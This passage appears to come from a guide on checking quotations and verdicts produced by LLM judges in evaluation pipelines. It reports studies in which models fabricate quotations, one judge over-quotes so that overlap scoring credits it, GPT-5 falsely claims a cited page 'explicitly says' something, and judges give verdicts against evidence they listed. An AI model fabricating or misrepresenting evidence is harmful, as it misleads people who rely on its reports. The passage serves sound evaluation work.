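If there are too many discarded quotations to read, an LLM can sort them and a person can check a sample. In *VetScore*, a classifier sorted unmatched excerpts into formatting changes, faithful paraphrases and fabrications, and agreed with hand labels on 89 of 100. For Mistral Small 4, about 23% of all excerpts were paraphrases and more than 14% were at least partly fabricated. A better search might recover the paraphrases, but it should still reject the fabrications.

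The sample should also contain approximate matches that the program accepted, because confident matches to the wrong passage never appear among the discarded quotations.

### What a placed quotation does not prove

A quotation can be exact and in the right place while the judge's conclusion is wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a fact-checking procedure in which two models propose findings with quotations, a program checks each quotation, and another model judges what the quotation establishes without seeing what the first two concluded. A verdict needs at least one finding that passes both checks. Between 77% and 81% of these verdicts were correct, so about one in five was wrong despite having verified quotations.

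Scoring rules can also give too much credit for quoting. Kumar and colleagues compared the same judge with and without the source material, on 400 answers in which humans had marked 562 errors.

| How a complaint gets credit | Errors found without the source | Errors found with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Its quotation overlaps the marked error | 95% | 92% |
| A small LLM decides that it identifies the error | 65% | 91% |

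By the overlap rule, the judge that couldn't check the facts did slightly better, although the difference could be chance. It quoted so much text that its quotations overlapped most errors. In a related test, three judges flagged 73–80% of the text in error-free answers without the source and 25–57% with it. A judge that quoted every answer in full would find 100% of the errors by the overlap rule, so recall based on overlap should be reported with a measure of false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues used an F1 score, which penalizes excess text, the three judges scored 0.19–0.22 without the source and 0.34–0.48 with it.

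An LLM is also a poor substitute for a program at checking whether a quotation exists. Verma gave GPT-5 legal passages that cited the wrong page of the right case, together with the text of that page. Many of the passages contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were not on the cited page. In one example, the passage quoted a rule about reading statements in context, but the page was about competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar.

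Telling GPT-5 to check for quoted words and page-level support raised the share of wrong pages it caught in court opinions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but also raised the share of valid citations it wrongly rejected from 11.6% to 16.9%. A string search would have flagged most of the missed quotations with almost no compute, though it would need to allow for the brackets and ellipses common in legal writing.

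Even a real and relevant quotation may support only part of a claim. In the clinical study, all of claude-opus-5's quotations passed the check, but they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. In one claim, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, while the quotation included the dose but not the week. In most cases, the missing evidence was elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

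The verdict can also contradict evidence the judge itself listed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that gave one-sided verdicts on claims with mixed evidence. When the judges first had to list the evidence for and against each claim, they usually wrote down the evidence against their eventual verdict. Two open-weight judges did so less often, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 cases.

If the judge checks a text against a source, the pipeline can require it to identify both the faulty passage and the source passage it contradicts. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every reported error, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall dropped by only half a point. A program can check that both passages exist, but a person or another model must still decide whether they conflict.

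Changing the source tests whether the judge uses it. Anichkov and colleagues replaced the ethics clause shown to their judge with one from another profession, and 91.3% of its violation verdicts changed to no violation. If a judge that compares a report with data marks a date as an error, a developer could change the date in the data to match the report. If the judge still marks the date as an error, its verdict doesn't depend on the data, even if the quotation is exact and correctly placed.
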